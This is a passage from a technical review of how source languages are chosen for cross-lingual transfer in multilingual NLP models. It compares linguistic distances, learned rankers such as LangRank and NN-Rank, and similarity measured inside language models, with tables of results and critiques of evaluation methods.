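Even the worst possible order scores 0.68, because there are only three sources and all of them count. Lin and colleagues used a stricter version. They gave the best source a relevance of 10, gave every source below the top ten a relevance of 0, and scored only the first three positions of the predicted ranking. The best source is worth 1,023 and the next best 511, so a ranker that lists the second, third and fourth best sources in that order scores 0.50. A random order of 29 sources would average about 0.10, and a random order of 60 about 0.05.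 NDCG scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same relevances, cut-off and number of candidates.

NDCG also ignores how far apart the sources' scores are. If the four best sources are within half a point of each other, the developer loses almost nothing by following the ranker in the last example. In *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ng and colleagues instead use selection loss as their main measure, because it directly shows how much the score drops when the wrong source is chosen.

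### Single measures against the combined model

The table shows the average NDCG, multiplied by 100, for Lin and colleagues' four tasks. Entity linking means matching a name in a text to its entry in an English knowledge base.

| Used to rank the sources | Parsing | Entity linking | Tagging | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 52.3 | 30.7 | 13.4 | 28.6 |
| Geographic distance | 46.4 | 49.5 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
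| Phonological distance | 43.4 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Genealogical distance | 32.0 | 50.9 | 14.8 | 24.2 |
| Inventory distance | 23.5 | 41.3 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| Syntactic distance | 22.9 | 46.4 | 4.1 | 14.8 |
| LangRank, URIEL distances only | 59.6 | 58.1 | 16.6 | 32.6 |
| LangRank, dataset features only | 65.0 | 17.0 | 26.5 | 53.7 |
| LangRank, all features | 65.0 | 63.0 | 28.9 | 51.1 |

LangRank beats each individual measure on every task, both with all features and with the URIEL distances alone, though in tagging the URIEL distances alone win only narrowly. The best individual measure changes from task to task, so a developer relying on one would have to know in advance which to use.

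LangRank is less useful in practice than you would expect from its ranking scores. In tagging, its NDCG is nearly double that of the best single measure. But when Lin and colleagues trained a tagger on each of the top few recommended languages and kept the best tagger, LangRank's recommendations led to about the same accuracy as the single measure's.

For translation from Bengali, ranking source languages by geographic distance selects Burmese, Hindi and Marathi, which were actually the 30th, 27th and 41st best sources. LangRank selects Hungarian, Turkish and Persian, which were the 1st, 2nd and 4th. Hungarian and Turkish happened to help many targets, and LangRank had learned to fall back on them when it found no good match. A measure of similarity to Bengali cannot capture how useful a source is in general.

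In entity linking for Telugu, LangRank's first three choices were Amharic, Oromo and Malay, whose actual ranks as sources were 6th, 40th and 7th. Ranking by inventory distance alone identified the two best sources, Hindi and Panjabi. The entity linking data had only nine target languages, so LangRank was trained on the other eight, none of which resembled Telugu. Its first choice was the best source for seven of the nine targets.

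### Weighing the low score for syntax

Syntactic distance does badly in this table, even for parsing, where it had the highest correlation with transfer in Blaschke and colleagues' study. The earlier explanation, that models were trained on the target language, applies to only some of Lin and colleagues' tasks.

The parsing and entity linking experiments were entirely zero-shot, while every translation model trained on the source and target languages together. The tagging experiments were mixed because Lin and colleagues added target-language data wherever it existed. Their count of 1,545 pairs for 26 targets and 60 sources implies that 15 targets had such data and 11 had none.

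Training on the target language could explain why syntactic distance did no better in tagging (4.1) than a random order would, but it can't explain the score of 22.9 in parsing.

The other scores suggest that the table is a poor test of whether grammar matters. In parsing, where grammar should matter, phonological distance scores 43.4, nearly twice as much as syntactic distance, although a parser that reads text has no obvious use for sounds. In entity linking, syntactic distance does well, scoring 46.4, although grammar can't matter there because the models trained on lists of names that contain no sentences. The scores probably depend on which measure happened to rank a few good sources near the top for a small set of languages. Entity linking has nine target languages, so if one went from complete failure to a perfect ranking, the average would rise by 11 points, more than the gap between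 syntactic and genealogical distance. In parsing, the same change would raise the average by 3.3 points.

Measuring only the top three also doesn't show how well syntactic similarity orders distant sources, which is its main strength. The distances came from the original URIEL, which has faults in how it treats missing values. Blaschke and colleagues' results are better evidence for choosing a source for zero-shot parsing, since they cover five times as many targets and skip missing features.

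### Rankers for pretrained models

Lin and colleagues trained their ranker on results from networks without multilingual pretraining, so it may not suit XLM-R. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) therefore compares the ranker they released with new versions trained on scores from mBERT and XLM-R.

Rice, Marashian and colleagues (2025) directly compared old and new networks in *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture*. They limited every source language to 2,000 lines of tagging data, because differences in dataset size can hide the effect of grammar. They trained three kinds of tagger on 18 source languages and tested them on 21 target languages, 15 of which are Indo-European. They fine-tuned XLM-R and mBERT only on the source language. The older networks, biLSTMs, had no pretraining but were also trained on 500 sentences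 in the target language, so their results are not zero-shot.

Rice and colleagues also changed how the ranker receives typological information. In one version, it gets a single distance for each of syntax, phonology and sound inventory. In the other, it gets a vector whose value for each feature is 1 if both languages have the feature and 0 otherwise. If one language has the values (1, 0, 1) and the other (1, 1, 0), the vector for the pair is (1, 0, 0). The vector lets the ranker learn that some features matter more than others, but a 0 doesn't show whether both languages lack the feature or only one does.

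The table gives NDCG over the first five positions, where a random order would score about 0.2. In each cell, the first figure is for URIEL's syntactic features and the second is for Grambank's. All versions include genealogical and geographic distance.

| Other features given to the ranker | biLSTM | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single distances | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
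| Full vectors | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Single distances and dataset features | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Full vectors and dataset features | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.67 |

Without dataset features, replacing single distances with full vectors raised NDCG by 0.148 on average. Rice and colleagues conclude that single distances are too coarse for choosing a source language. However, most of this gain comes from the biLSTMs, for which NDCG rose by about 0.31, compared with only 0.07 for XLM-R and mBERT together. When the ranker also had dataset features, full vectors added just 0.01 on average. The evidence for using full vectors is therefore modest for zero-shot transfer with a pretrained model, and it is weakest for developers who already have text in both languages.

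The evidence favoring Grambank over URIEL is also weak. Grambank's average NDCG is higher for XLM-R (0.734 against 0.713) and the biLSTMs (0.681 against 0.670), and equal for mBERT. But when the XLM-R ranker had only single distances, URIEL did better by 0.07. Rice and colleagues don't test the differences for significance. If NDCG has a standard deviation of 0.2 across targets, an average over 21 of them has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than any of the differences between the two databases' averages. The databases also had their missing values filled in by different methods, and URIEL's filled values partly reflect ancestry, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of database.

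Rice and colleagues also ranked all the language pairs by tagging accuracy, separately for XLM-R and the biLSTMs. They conclude that XLM-R does relatively well with related languages and biLSTMs with unrelated ones. But the ten pairs that most favour the biLSTMs all have Catalan, Galician or French as the target. The 500 target-language sentences may have been enough for the biLSTMs to learn those three languages, whatever the source language.

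### Forecasting scores instead of ranks

A developer can't tell from a ranking whether even the best source will be good enough. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) used similar models to predict the score itself. They trained boosted trees on results that included Lin and colleagues' matrices. For parsing, the typical error was 6.2 points, compared with 12.1 when guessing the target's average score with other sources. The corresponding errors were 7.4 and 8.9 for tagging, and 7.8 and 8.6 for entity linking. For these last two tasks, guessing the average was therefore nearly as accurate as using the full model. The researchers split the source-target pairs at random, so nearly every target in the test data had appeared in training with another source.

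Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models*, applied the idea to mBERT and XLM-R and held out whole target languages. Their forecasts for a new language were hardly better than guessing the overall average, and sometimes worse. With mBERT, the forecasts had an average error of 10.2 points for tagging and 15.5 for entity recognition, while guessing the average gave errors of 10.0 and 13.7. The forecasts were slightly better only for inference (2.8 against 3.3).

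The same study seems to show that such a model can rank well even when its forecasts are poor. When Srinivasan and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on mixtures of languages, their predictor picked the better of two mixtures for a new target 93% of the time for tagging, 90% for entity recognition and 96% for inference. But they had dropped the similarity features from this version because these hadn't clearly improved the forecasts. The predictor's only inputs were the amount of training data from each language and two facts about the target. It had probably learned which mixtures work well for most targets, much as LangRank learned to recommend Hungarian and Turkish.

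Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models*, addressed the shortage of data by learning from 11 tasks together, many of which had test sets in fewer than a dozen languages. For XLM-R, this gave an average prediction error of 5.0 points, compared with 5.5 for the best single-task method.

The last two studies disagree about the tasks for which vocabulary overlap matters most. In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, overlap accounts for 2–3% of total feature importance for inference, 10–13% for tagging and 22–23% for entity recognition. Ahuja and colleagues found that it mattered most for retrieving matching sentences and for classifying sentences, including inference. Two differences may explain the disagreement. Ahuja and colleagues used English as the only source, and in Srinivasan and colleagues' inference results,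 a target's score hardly depended on the source, so there was almost no variation between sources for overlap to explain.

### Why a high importance does not show a cause

Feature importance measures how much a predictor uses each feature, but papers calculate it in different ways. Lin and colleagues counted how often the decision trees split on the feature. Rice and colleagues added up the gain, which is how much those splits reduced the error. Ahuja and colleagues used SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature raises or lowers each prediction.

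In Rice and colleagues' fullest model, genealogical distance has the highest gain for both pretrained models (273 for XLM-R and 283 for mBERT), followed by word overlap (103 and 131). For the biLSTMs, word overlap has a higher gain (264) than genealogical distance (101). Rice and colleagues suggest that pretraining may already give XLM-R and mBERT some of what shared words would otherwise provide.

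A tagger has no access to the family tree, so ancestry can help it only through the words and grammar that related languages share. The importance of ancestry in the ranking model therefore doesn't show that ancestry itself causes good transfer or that grammar hardly matters. Rice and colleagues suggest that genealogical distance may be a proxy for many of the other features, and cite Skirgård and colleagues' finding that ancestry explains most of the variation in nearly all Grambank features. Once the model's decision trees have split the source languages by ancestry, grammar adds little information.

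A feature's measured importance also depends on how the information is divided among features. Genealogical distance is a single number, so it carries all the importance of relatedness, whereas Rice and colleagues' ranker receives typology as 299 separate yes/no features. Those features could have a larger total gain than genealogical distance without any one of them ranking near the top. Measuring importance by the number of splits also favors continuous features, because a tree can split on one many times along a path, at different thresholds, but only once on a yes/no feature. In Lin and colleagues' translation ranker, the ratio of dataset sizes and the difference in type-token ratio are both among the most important features, but they score just 3.7 and 2.5 when each is used alone to rank sources.

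A measure's importance can also change with the statistical method. When Ahuja and colleagues fitted a separate linear model to each task, the amount of pretraining text was important for tagging and negligible for inference. When they fitted all the tasks together, using the same transfer results, the amount of text mattered more for inference than for tagging.

A feature may look important because it has better data. Geographic distance was the most important of the relatedness measures for every task in Ahuja and colleagues' study, while genealogical similarity was never selected. They point out that URIEL has locations for every language but lacks syntactic and phonological data for most. To test whether a feature affects transfer, researchers must change only that feature, as in the experiments that removed shared tokens. Importance is still useful for deciding which features to collect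 for a ranker. Harmsen and colleagues, for example, built a forest of decision trees from typological features alone.

### Whether better distances give better rankings

If faulty distances make LangRank's rankings worse, correcting them should improve the rankings. Khan and colleagues reran LangRank on Lin and colleagues' four tasks with distances from URIEL+, after filling in the missing values. The table gives NDCG multiplied by 100, first with URIEL and then with URIEL+.

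| Features | Parsing | Entity linking | Tagging | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language distances only | 73.2 → 70.4 | 64.7 → 66.4 | 18.3 → 20.4 | 35.2 → 35.4 |
| All features | 70.2 → 75.3 | 68.3 → 67.2 | 27.5 → 28.8 | 49.9 → 55.5 |

Six of the eight scores rose. Averaged over the two rows, the gains were 1.2 points for parsing, 0.3 for entity linking, 1.7 for tagging and 2.9 for translation. Only the gain for translation was statistically significant, and translation was not zero-shot. The distances alone improved translation by just 0.2 points. Parsing got worse by 2.8 points in one version and improved by 5.1 in the other, which suggests that differences of a few points can easily be chance.

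These scores aren't comparable with those from 2019. Khan and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the original results, and they replaced 2^γ − 1 in the NDCG formula with γ because this brought their scores closer to the original ones. The change makes NDCG much more lenient. A ranker that lists the second, third and fourth best sources would get 0.89 instead of 0.50.

A more thorough repair came in October 2025. In *Modality Matching Matters*, Ng and colleagues replaced all three types of URIEL+ distance:

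- For typology, they used the groups of correlated features described earlier, 325 in all.
- For geography, they replaced the single point on the map with the share of each language's speakers in each country. The distance is the least average distance that one population would have to move to match the other. If half of one language's speakers live alongside the speakers of another and half live 10,000 km away, the average move is 5,000 km, a distance of 0.25 on URIEL's scale.
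- For genealogy, they placed the whole Glottolog tree in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the room available grows as fast as a branching tree. This helps to separate close relatives from distant ones. URIEL+'s vectors give a shared branch like Germanic no more weight than a shared family like Indo-European.

They then trained LangRank on nine datasets, with language distances as its only features. They measured loss as the percentage by which its top-ranked source scored below the best source. If the top-ranked source scores 30 and the best scores 40, the loss is 25%. The middle columns show the change in loss, in percentage points, when they replaced one distance at a time, so negative numbers are improvements.

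| Dataset | Loss with URIEL+ | New typology | New geography | New genealogy | Plain average of new distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 6.2 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 3.5 |
| Parsing, Lin and colleagues' data | 11.4 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.9 | 9.9 |
| Parsing, newer data | 35.6 | −1.8 | +0.7 | −3.9 | 36.7 |
| Tagging, Lin and colleagues' data | 27.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −1.0 | 22.8 |
| Tagging, newer data | 27.4 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.6 | 21.3 |
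| Entity linking | 30.0 | −1.2 | −7.4 | +3.6 | 25.6 |
| Translation | 12.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −4.5 | 11.2 |
| Topics (SIB-200) | 16.9 | −1.4 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 14.4 |
| Topics (Taxi1500) | 38.1 | −0.9 | −2.1 | +2.7 | 46.7 |

The new typology cut the loss for inference by more than a third, and the new genealogy did the same for translation. But the new genealogy made both topic classification results worse, and the 2.7-point increase in loss for Taxi1500 is far larger than its standard error of 0.2. A more accurate family tree therefore does not always predict transfer better.

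Most of the transfer models in this study were fairly old, so Ng and colleagues repeated the Taxi1500 test with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a generative model. The new typology again reduced the loss (by 1.2 points) and the new genealogy again increased it (by 1.0), but the new geography no longer helped.

For the last column of the table, Ng and colleagues averaged the three new distances and chose the closest source, without training a ranker. This gave a smaller loss than LangRank with the older URIEL+ distances on seven of the nine datasets. The comparison favours the average, because only the average uses the new distances. Adding up the three changes in each row gives a rough estimate of how LangRank would do with all the new distances. By this estimate, the average still has the smaller loss on five datasets: inference, SIB-200, both tagging datasets and Lin and colleagues' parsing data. LangRank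 is clearly better for translation (about 6 against 11.2), the newer parsing data (31 against 36.7) and Taxi1500 (38 against 46.7).

When only language distances are available, training a ranker often brings little or no benefit over averaging them, and averaging doesn't require a transfer matrix. A ranker is more useful when it can also use dataset features, which Ng and colleagues left out. Lin and colleagues found that adding these features to the URIEL distances raised NDCG from 16.6 to 28.9 for tagging and from 32.6 to 51.1 for translation.

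## Similarity measured inside the language model

The URIEL distance between Danish and Faroese is the same for every language model. But transfer between two languages depends on how the model represents them, which varies with its pretraining data. Several research groups have therefore measured similarity by comparing a model's representations of the two languages directly.

### From translated sentences to one number

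Lin, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *mPLM-Sim*, measured it in four steps:

1. They took 500 sentences that exist in translation in every language, mostly from FLORES-200, a collection covering about 200 languages.
2. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the representation of every token at one layer.
3. They averaged these over the sentence, which gives one vector per sentence. (For models that read from left to right, later tokens counted for more.)
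4. They calculated the cosine similarity between each sentence and its translation, and averaged the results.

Suppose a toy model with only two numbers per vector represents three Danish sentences as (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and their Faroese translations as (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The cosines are:

| | Faroese 1 | Faroese 2 | Faroese 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
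| Danish 2 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Danish 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |

The translations, on the diagonal, have an average cosine of 0.93. The average of all nine cells is 0.73, so even sentences with different meanings look alike. The cosine gap is the difference between the two averages, here 0.20. It can be tiny in real models: in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, it averaged 0.035 for AfriBERTa and 0.004 for Serengeti, another model for African languages. Another measure is retrieval accuracy, the share of Danish sentences whose most similar Faroese sentence is the correct translation. In this example it is 100%.

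Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares patterns instead of positions. It starts by subtracting each language's average vector from all its sentences. It then makes a table *K* of how similar the Danish sentences are to each other (multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the products), and a table *L* of the same for Faroese. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

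CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.89 in the example. If we rotated all the Faroese vectors by 90 degrees, CKA would still be 0.89, because the Faroese sentences would be just as similar to each other as before, but the average cosine between translations would drop from 0.93 to −0.20. An output layer trained on the Danish vectors would then probably mislabel the Faroese ones, so a high CKA doesn't guarantee transfer.

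*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had each been trained separately on one of nine languages, with no shared vocabulary or parameters. CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences of one language. Yet one model can't use another's vectors directly, so the researchers first had to find a rotation that lined up the two sets. They could then insert the English model's representation into the German model, which usually made the German model give the English model's answer to a factual question.

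This may be why CKA did badly in the African study. Its average Spearman correlation with transfer over nine combinations of model and task was 0.10, compared with 0.41 for the cosine gap and 0.40 for retrieval accuracy. *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (Del and Fishel, 2022) had already described a case in which CKA failed to detect similarity between languages in a model's deeper layers. However, Philippy and colleagues found that CKA correlates with transfer in prompted models more strongly than linguistic similarity does.

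The choice of layer matters too. In mPLM-Sim, similarity at the embedding layer, before the model uses any context, mostly reflected shared vocabulary. Layers 1 and 2 worked best for choosing a source language for tagging and entity recognition, and the middle layers worked best for sentence classification. A developer without transfer scores can't find the best layer for a new task, but a poor choice may do little harm, because every layer except the embedding layer led to better average results than any linguistic measure.

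### Choosing between six source languages

Lin, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Glot500, a model covering more than 500 languages, on Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For each target, they used whichever of the six was most similar by each measure. On four tasks with between 44 and 130 target languages, choosing by the model's own similarity improved average results by 1% to 2% over the linguistic measures. Individual languages changed much more:

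| Task | Target | Closest source by genealogy | Score | Closest source in the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Japanese | English | 16.5 | Chinese | 53.4 |
| Tagging | Maltese | Arabic | 60.3 | Spanish | 79.8 |
| Entity recognition | Burmese | Chinese | 45.5 | Hindi | 60.7 |
| Entity recognition | Sundanese | English | 57.7 | Spanish | 49.0 |
| Topics (Taxi1500) | Dutch | English | 71.3 | Spanish | 62.8 |

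The family tree is not always a good guide to the best source language. Maltese descends from Arabic, but Spanish is a much better source for it because Maltese uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed heavily from Italian. For Dutch, the family tree is the better guide, since choosing Spanish over English lowered the score by 8.5 points.

A few languages account for much of the average gain. In tagging, the three largest improvements over the genealogical measure (for Japanese, Maltese and Wolof) total 64 points, or about 1 point when averaged over 60 targets. Japanese has no relative among the six candidates, so genealogy gave no basis for choosing among them. Lin, Hu and colleagues used English whenever lang2vec lacked the data for a linguistic measure. Part of the gain is therefore an improvement over using English by default, and the gain might have been smaller with more candidate sources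 and more complete linguistic data.

### Ranking sources by nearest neighbours

*Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (October 2025) introduces NN-Rank, a method that doesn't need translations. It runs unlabelled text in the target language and in every candidate source language through mBERT or XLM-R. For each word piece in the target text, it finds the five source word pieces with the most similar representations in layer 8 and gives one vote for each to the dataset it came from. It then ranks the datasets by number of votes.

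For the French word *probablement* ("probably"), the five nearest neighbours were Italian *probabilmente*, English *likely*, Slovenian *verjetno*, Catalan *probablement* and Portuguese *provavelmente*. Each of the five datasets received a vote, even though the English and Slovenian words look nothing like the French one. Using layer 8 instead of the embedding layer raised NDCG by 4 to 12 points, so similarity in context adds information beyond the word pieces.

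The researchers compared NN-Rank with the released version of LangRank. The table shows results for the largest candidate pool, which covers 51 source languages, with NN-Rank using mBERT's representations. NDCG is calculated over the first five positions and multiplied by 100. The last two columns give the average accuracy or F1 of models trained on the five top-ranked datasets.

| Task and fine-tuned model | NDCG, NN-Rank | NDCG, LangRank | Score, NN-Rank | Score, LangRank |
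|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, mBERT | 44.5 | 9.0 | 73.4 | 58.7 |
| Tagging, XLM-R | 42.0 | 8.9 | 75.7 | 60.1 |
| Entity recognition, mBERT | 44.1 | 25.9 | 59.6 | 57.1 |
| Entity recognition, XLM-R | 41.4 | 29.7 | 58.7 | 57.2 |

The 15-point lead in tagging overstates the benefit of measuring similarity inside the model. With 78 candidate datasets, a random order would have an NDCG of about 5, so LangRank did little better than chance. Retraining it on mBERT's scores raised its NDCG only to 12.6. When the researchers kept only source datasets with at least 15,000 training examples, NN-Rank's lead shrank to 4.0 points for mBERT and 2.4 for XLM-R. Much of the larger lead probably came from NN-Rank consistently placing bad datasets near the bottom, while LangRank scattered them through the ranking.

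NN-Rank's advantage also depends on having suitable text. In the main test, the target text came from the same collection as the test sentences. The researchers repeated the entity recognition test with Bible translations for both source and target, since these exist in about 1,600 languages. NN-Rank still had the higher NDCG, but its lead in F1 fell below 1 point. When only the target text came from the Bible, LangRank's choices scored 1 to 2 points higher in F1. These results favor using Bibles for the source languages too when a developer has only a Bible in the target language.

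The amount of text seems to matter less. With only 25 target word pieces, the median NDCG was 92.8% of its value with all the data. But the researchers drew those pieces at random from a much larger text, each with its own context, so 25 words from a single paragraph might do worse. Rankings were poorer for languages that mBERT represents badly, though on average still better than LangRank's.

NN-Rank chose source languages for XLM-R taggers slightly better with mBERT's representations than with XLM-R's own (42.0 against 39.8 NDCG), which doesn't fit the idea that each model needs its own measure. The researchers suggest that languages are better aligned in mBERT because all its pretraining text came from Wikipedia. Either way, part of what NN-Rank measures is not specific to the model being fine-tuned.

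The study makes no comparison with a single linguistic criterion, such as choosing the closest relative. The African study includes one, but reports correlations instead of losses. For entity recognition and tagging, the cosine gap had an average correlation of 0.50 with transfer, compared with 0.44 for URIEL's genealogical distance. The cosine gap had the higher correlation for AfriBERTa and Serengeti, but genealogical distance had the higher correlation on both tasks for the third model, AfroXLM-R (0.43 against 0.37, and 0.65 against 0.49). With only 12 languages, the overall result is closer to a tie than a win for either measure.

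### Similarity based on a model's results

Language similarity can also be measured from a model's behaviour instead of its representations. For *How to Improve LLMs’ Performance on Specific Languages*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a dataset with the same 61,518 questions in each of 31 languages, covering 135 tasks. They derived one measure from the pattern of a model's performance in each language, another from how well training transfers between languages, and a third from both together. All three were better than linguistic similarity for choosing which language to fine-tune on, and the combined measure was best.

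This is not very surprising, because the measure is based partly on transfer results. Using it is more like choosing a source language by its results on another task, which worked well for Blaschke and colleagues, than like using a similarity measure that requires no transfer tests. It also requires questions with known answers in the target language. Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on another language sometimes gave better results than fine-tuning on the target itself. No measure that treats a language as most similar to itself could predict this.

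### How far fine-tuning moves a language

The studies above compare two languages in one model. *Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer* compares one language with itself, before and after fine-tuning on another. The researchers fine-tuned mBERT on natural language inference in each of 15 languages in turn. For source *S*, target *T* and a given layer, they measured how much the target's representations had changed:

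change(S, T) = 1 − CKA(T before fine-tuning, T after fine-tuning on S)

A value of 0 means that the target language's sentences kept the same pattern of similarities. Larger changes correlated with better transfer in layer 11 (Pearson correlation of 0.71), but there was almost no correlation in layers 5 and 6. This makes sense if fine-tuning reorganises the upper layers for the task. When the target language's representations change too, the model is probably applying what it learned from the source language.

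Genealogical distance also correlated significantly with this change in every layer, and syntactic and geographic distance did so mostly in the last few layers. These three distances had the strongest correlations with transfer itself, at −0.32 to −0.34. Distances based on sounds showed almost no significant correlation with the change.

With English as the only source, the correlation between syntactic distance and transfer was much stronger, at −0.74. But data from a single source can't separate the effect of distance from the effects of the target languages themselves. The weaker correlation over all the sources is therefore better evidence, although it also pools the target languages.

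The researchers then tried to improve transfer to distant languages by freezing selected layers during fine-tuning on English. Freezing layer 2 changed the correlation between inventory distance and transfer from −0.491 to −0.479, and average accuracy from 66.7% to 66.5%. With so few targets, differences this small mean nothing. The main results come from 15 languages and a single task, on which the choice of source language seems to matter little. Developers would also still have to train a model on each candidate source language to use the measure, because the change is known only after fine-tuning.

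### Better prediction, weaker explanation

Similarity inside a model partly reflects the languages themselves. In Zhou and colleagues' separately trained models, CKA had a rank correlation of −0.64 with URIEL's syntactic distance, although the models had no shared tokens or joint training to bring related languages together. But CKA was also lower when the models were worse at predicting text (−0.43). A low CKA between two languages may therefore mean that they are very different or that a model predicts text in one of them poorly.

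In an ordinary multilingual model, the measured similarity of two languages may partly reflect how much pretraining data each had. *Language Ranker* found that in large language models, languages with plenty of data lie closer to English than languages with little. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) measures similarity by how much two languages activate the same units in LLaMA 3 and Mistral. The overlap was high within families but stopped matching the family tree when one language had much more data than the other. In mPLM-Sim, however, the amount of pretraining text had almost no correlation (−0.008) with how well the model's similarities agreed with genealogy. The number of languages from the same family correlated much more strongly with that agreement (0.62).

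Script also affects the result but doesn't determine it. Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, grouped 38 Indo-European languages by their representations and largely recovered the family tree. Slavic languages written in Cyrillic clustered separately from those written in Latin letters, but Hindi and Urdu stayed together despite their different scripts. Some models, including XLM-R, also paired Welsh with Greek, for no obvious reason. Across eight models, those that matched the tree more closely tended to be more accurate on inference (rank correlation 0.81). But this correlation compares models rather than source languages, and pretraining on more languages could improve both the match and the accuracy.

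These measures combine language, script and pretraining, which is useful to a developer because all three affect transfer, but a drawback for a researcher who wants to know why transfer works. If Danish and Faroese are close together in XLM-R, the measure can't show whether that is due to their grammar or to the Icelandic text in the pretraining data. A linguistic distance at least stays the same when the pretraining data changes.

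The measures also require access to the model's internal representations, which companies that offer a model only as an online service usually don't provide. And they require text in the target language (translated sentences for mPLM-Sim, ordinary text for NN-Rank). A family tree requires neither, so it can still be used for a language with hardly any digital text.

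## Whether similarity predicts transfer in large generative models

Most of the correlations between similarity and transfer were measured on mBERT and XLM-R, which have well under a billion parameters and must be trained on a task before they can do it. Generative models learn many tasks during pretraining and instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good answers). Researchers have tested whether similarity affects transfer in these models in three settings: pretraining on two languages at once, fine-tuning a model that already follows instructions, and prompting a model with worked examples in another language. The models tested have up to about 8 billion parameters, which is large compared with mBERT but small compared with the leading commercial models.

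### Pretraining on two languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how much text in one language helps a model learn another. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone and recorded its loss, meaning how badly it predicts unseen text. They then trained a second model on equal parts of source and target language, and noted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss in the target. With d₁ for the first amount and d₂ for the second, the bilingual transfer score is

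BTS = 2 − d₂/d₁

| Text the bilingual model needs | Of which target language | BTS |
|---|---|---|
| 63 billion tokens | 31.5 billion | 0.5 |
| 84 billion tokens | 42 billion | 0 |
| 105 billion tokens | 52.5 billion | −0.5 |

A score of 0 means that both models needed the same amount of target-language text, so the source language neither helped nor hurt. The score differs from a measure of zero-shot transfer on a task because the model reads billions of words in the target language and is tested only on how well it predicts text.

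On average, adding a second language made it harder for the model to learn the target language. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, which means the bilingual model needed about 12% more target-language text than the monolingual one. Pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39, or about 20% more text. Sharing a language family also raised the scores, but by less. Longpre and colleagues infer that shared vocabulary matters more than deeper similarities in grammar, although family membership is a crude measure of grammatical similarity.

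Scores for the two directions of a pair, such as Russian to Vietnamese and Vietnamese to Russian, had a correlation of only −0.11. This limits what a similarity measure can achieve, because it gives both directions the same value. If ρ is the correlation between directions, no symmetric measure can have a correlation with the scores above

√[(1 + ρ)/2]

which is 0.67 here. Pairs that share both family and script, such as French and Spanish, were the main exception, with similar scores in both directions.

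Languages interfered with each other less in larger models. Pairs that helped each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, gained modestly from a larger model, while interference in pairs such as English and Chinese moved closer to 0. The gap between good and bad source languages may therefore shrink further in models much larger than these.

The researchers estimated most of the matrix, although the abstract describes it as measured across 1,444 language pairs. They trained bilingual models for every pairing of ten languages, which gave 90 of the 1,406 scores possible between 38 different languages. To estimate the others, they took a model pretrained on about 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and tracked its loss in the rest. A random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are averaged) converted these results into transfer scores. It had four inputs: how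 much training on the source language improved the model in that language, the same figure for the target language, the difference between the two, and how much training on the source changed the loss in the target. Only the last depends on how the two languages interact. In cross-validation, the forest accounted for 85% of the variance in the measured scores, but those scores cover only the first ten languages, and every estimated score involves at least one language outside those ten.

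### Whether typological features measure similarity or identify languages

Harmsen and colleagues tried to predict the ATLAS scores from typological features for the 24 of the 38 languages with at least 70% coverage in Grambank. They read the scores off a published figure to one decimal place, and showed that rounding errors of this size hardly affect their results. A bigger concern is that few of the scores were measured directly. Grambank lacks Spanish and German, so the 24 languages include at most eight of the ten directly measured ones, and at most 56 of the 552 pairs have a measured score. The ATLAS forest predicted the rest, mainly from facts about individual languages.

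Their correlation of 0.705 for held-out languages looks very different next to the other predictors they tried under the same test:

| Information given to the model | Correlation with held-out scores |
|---|---|
| One typological similarity score | 0.037 |
| Six URIEL distances | 0.095 |
| Overlap of short character sequences | 0.225 |
| Script, family, branch, region and size of Wikipedia | 0.620 |
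| 387 typological features | 0.705 |

The first and last rows draw on the same databases. The first uses a similarity score, which reduces each pair of languages to one number and barely predicts transfer. The last uses a random forest that receives every feature of the source and target languages, plus a list of the features on which they differ, which is enough detail to identify individual languages.

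Suppose Urdu scores poorly with every partner. A decision tree can learn to predict a low score from a feature value that only Urdu has among the 24 languages. If the researchers then hold out Greek, the tree will still correctly predict a low score for Urdu and Greek, without comparing the two languages. Holding out one language doesn't prevent this, because the other language in each test pair also appears in the training data. Harmsen and colleagues also held out whole scripts and families, but the same problem remains for every pair with a partner outside the held-out group.

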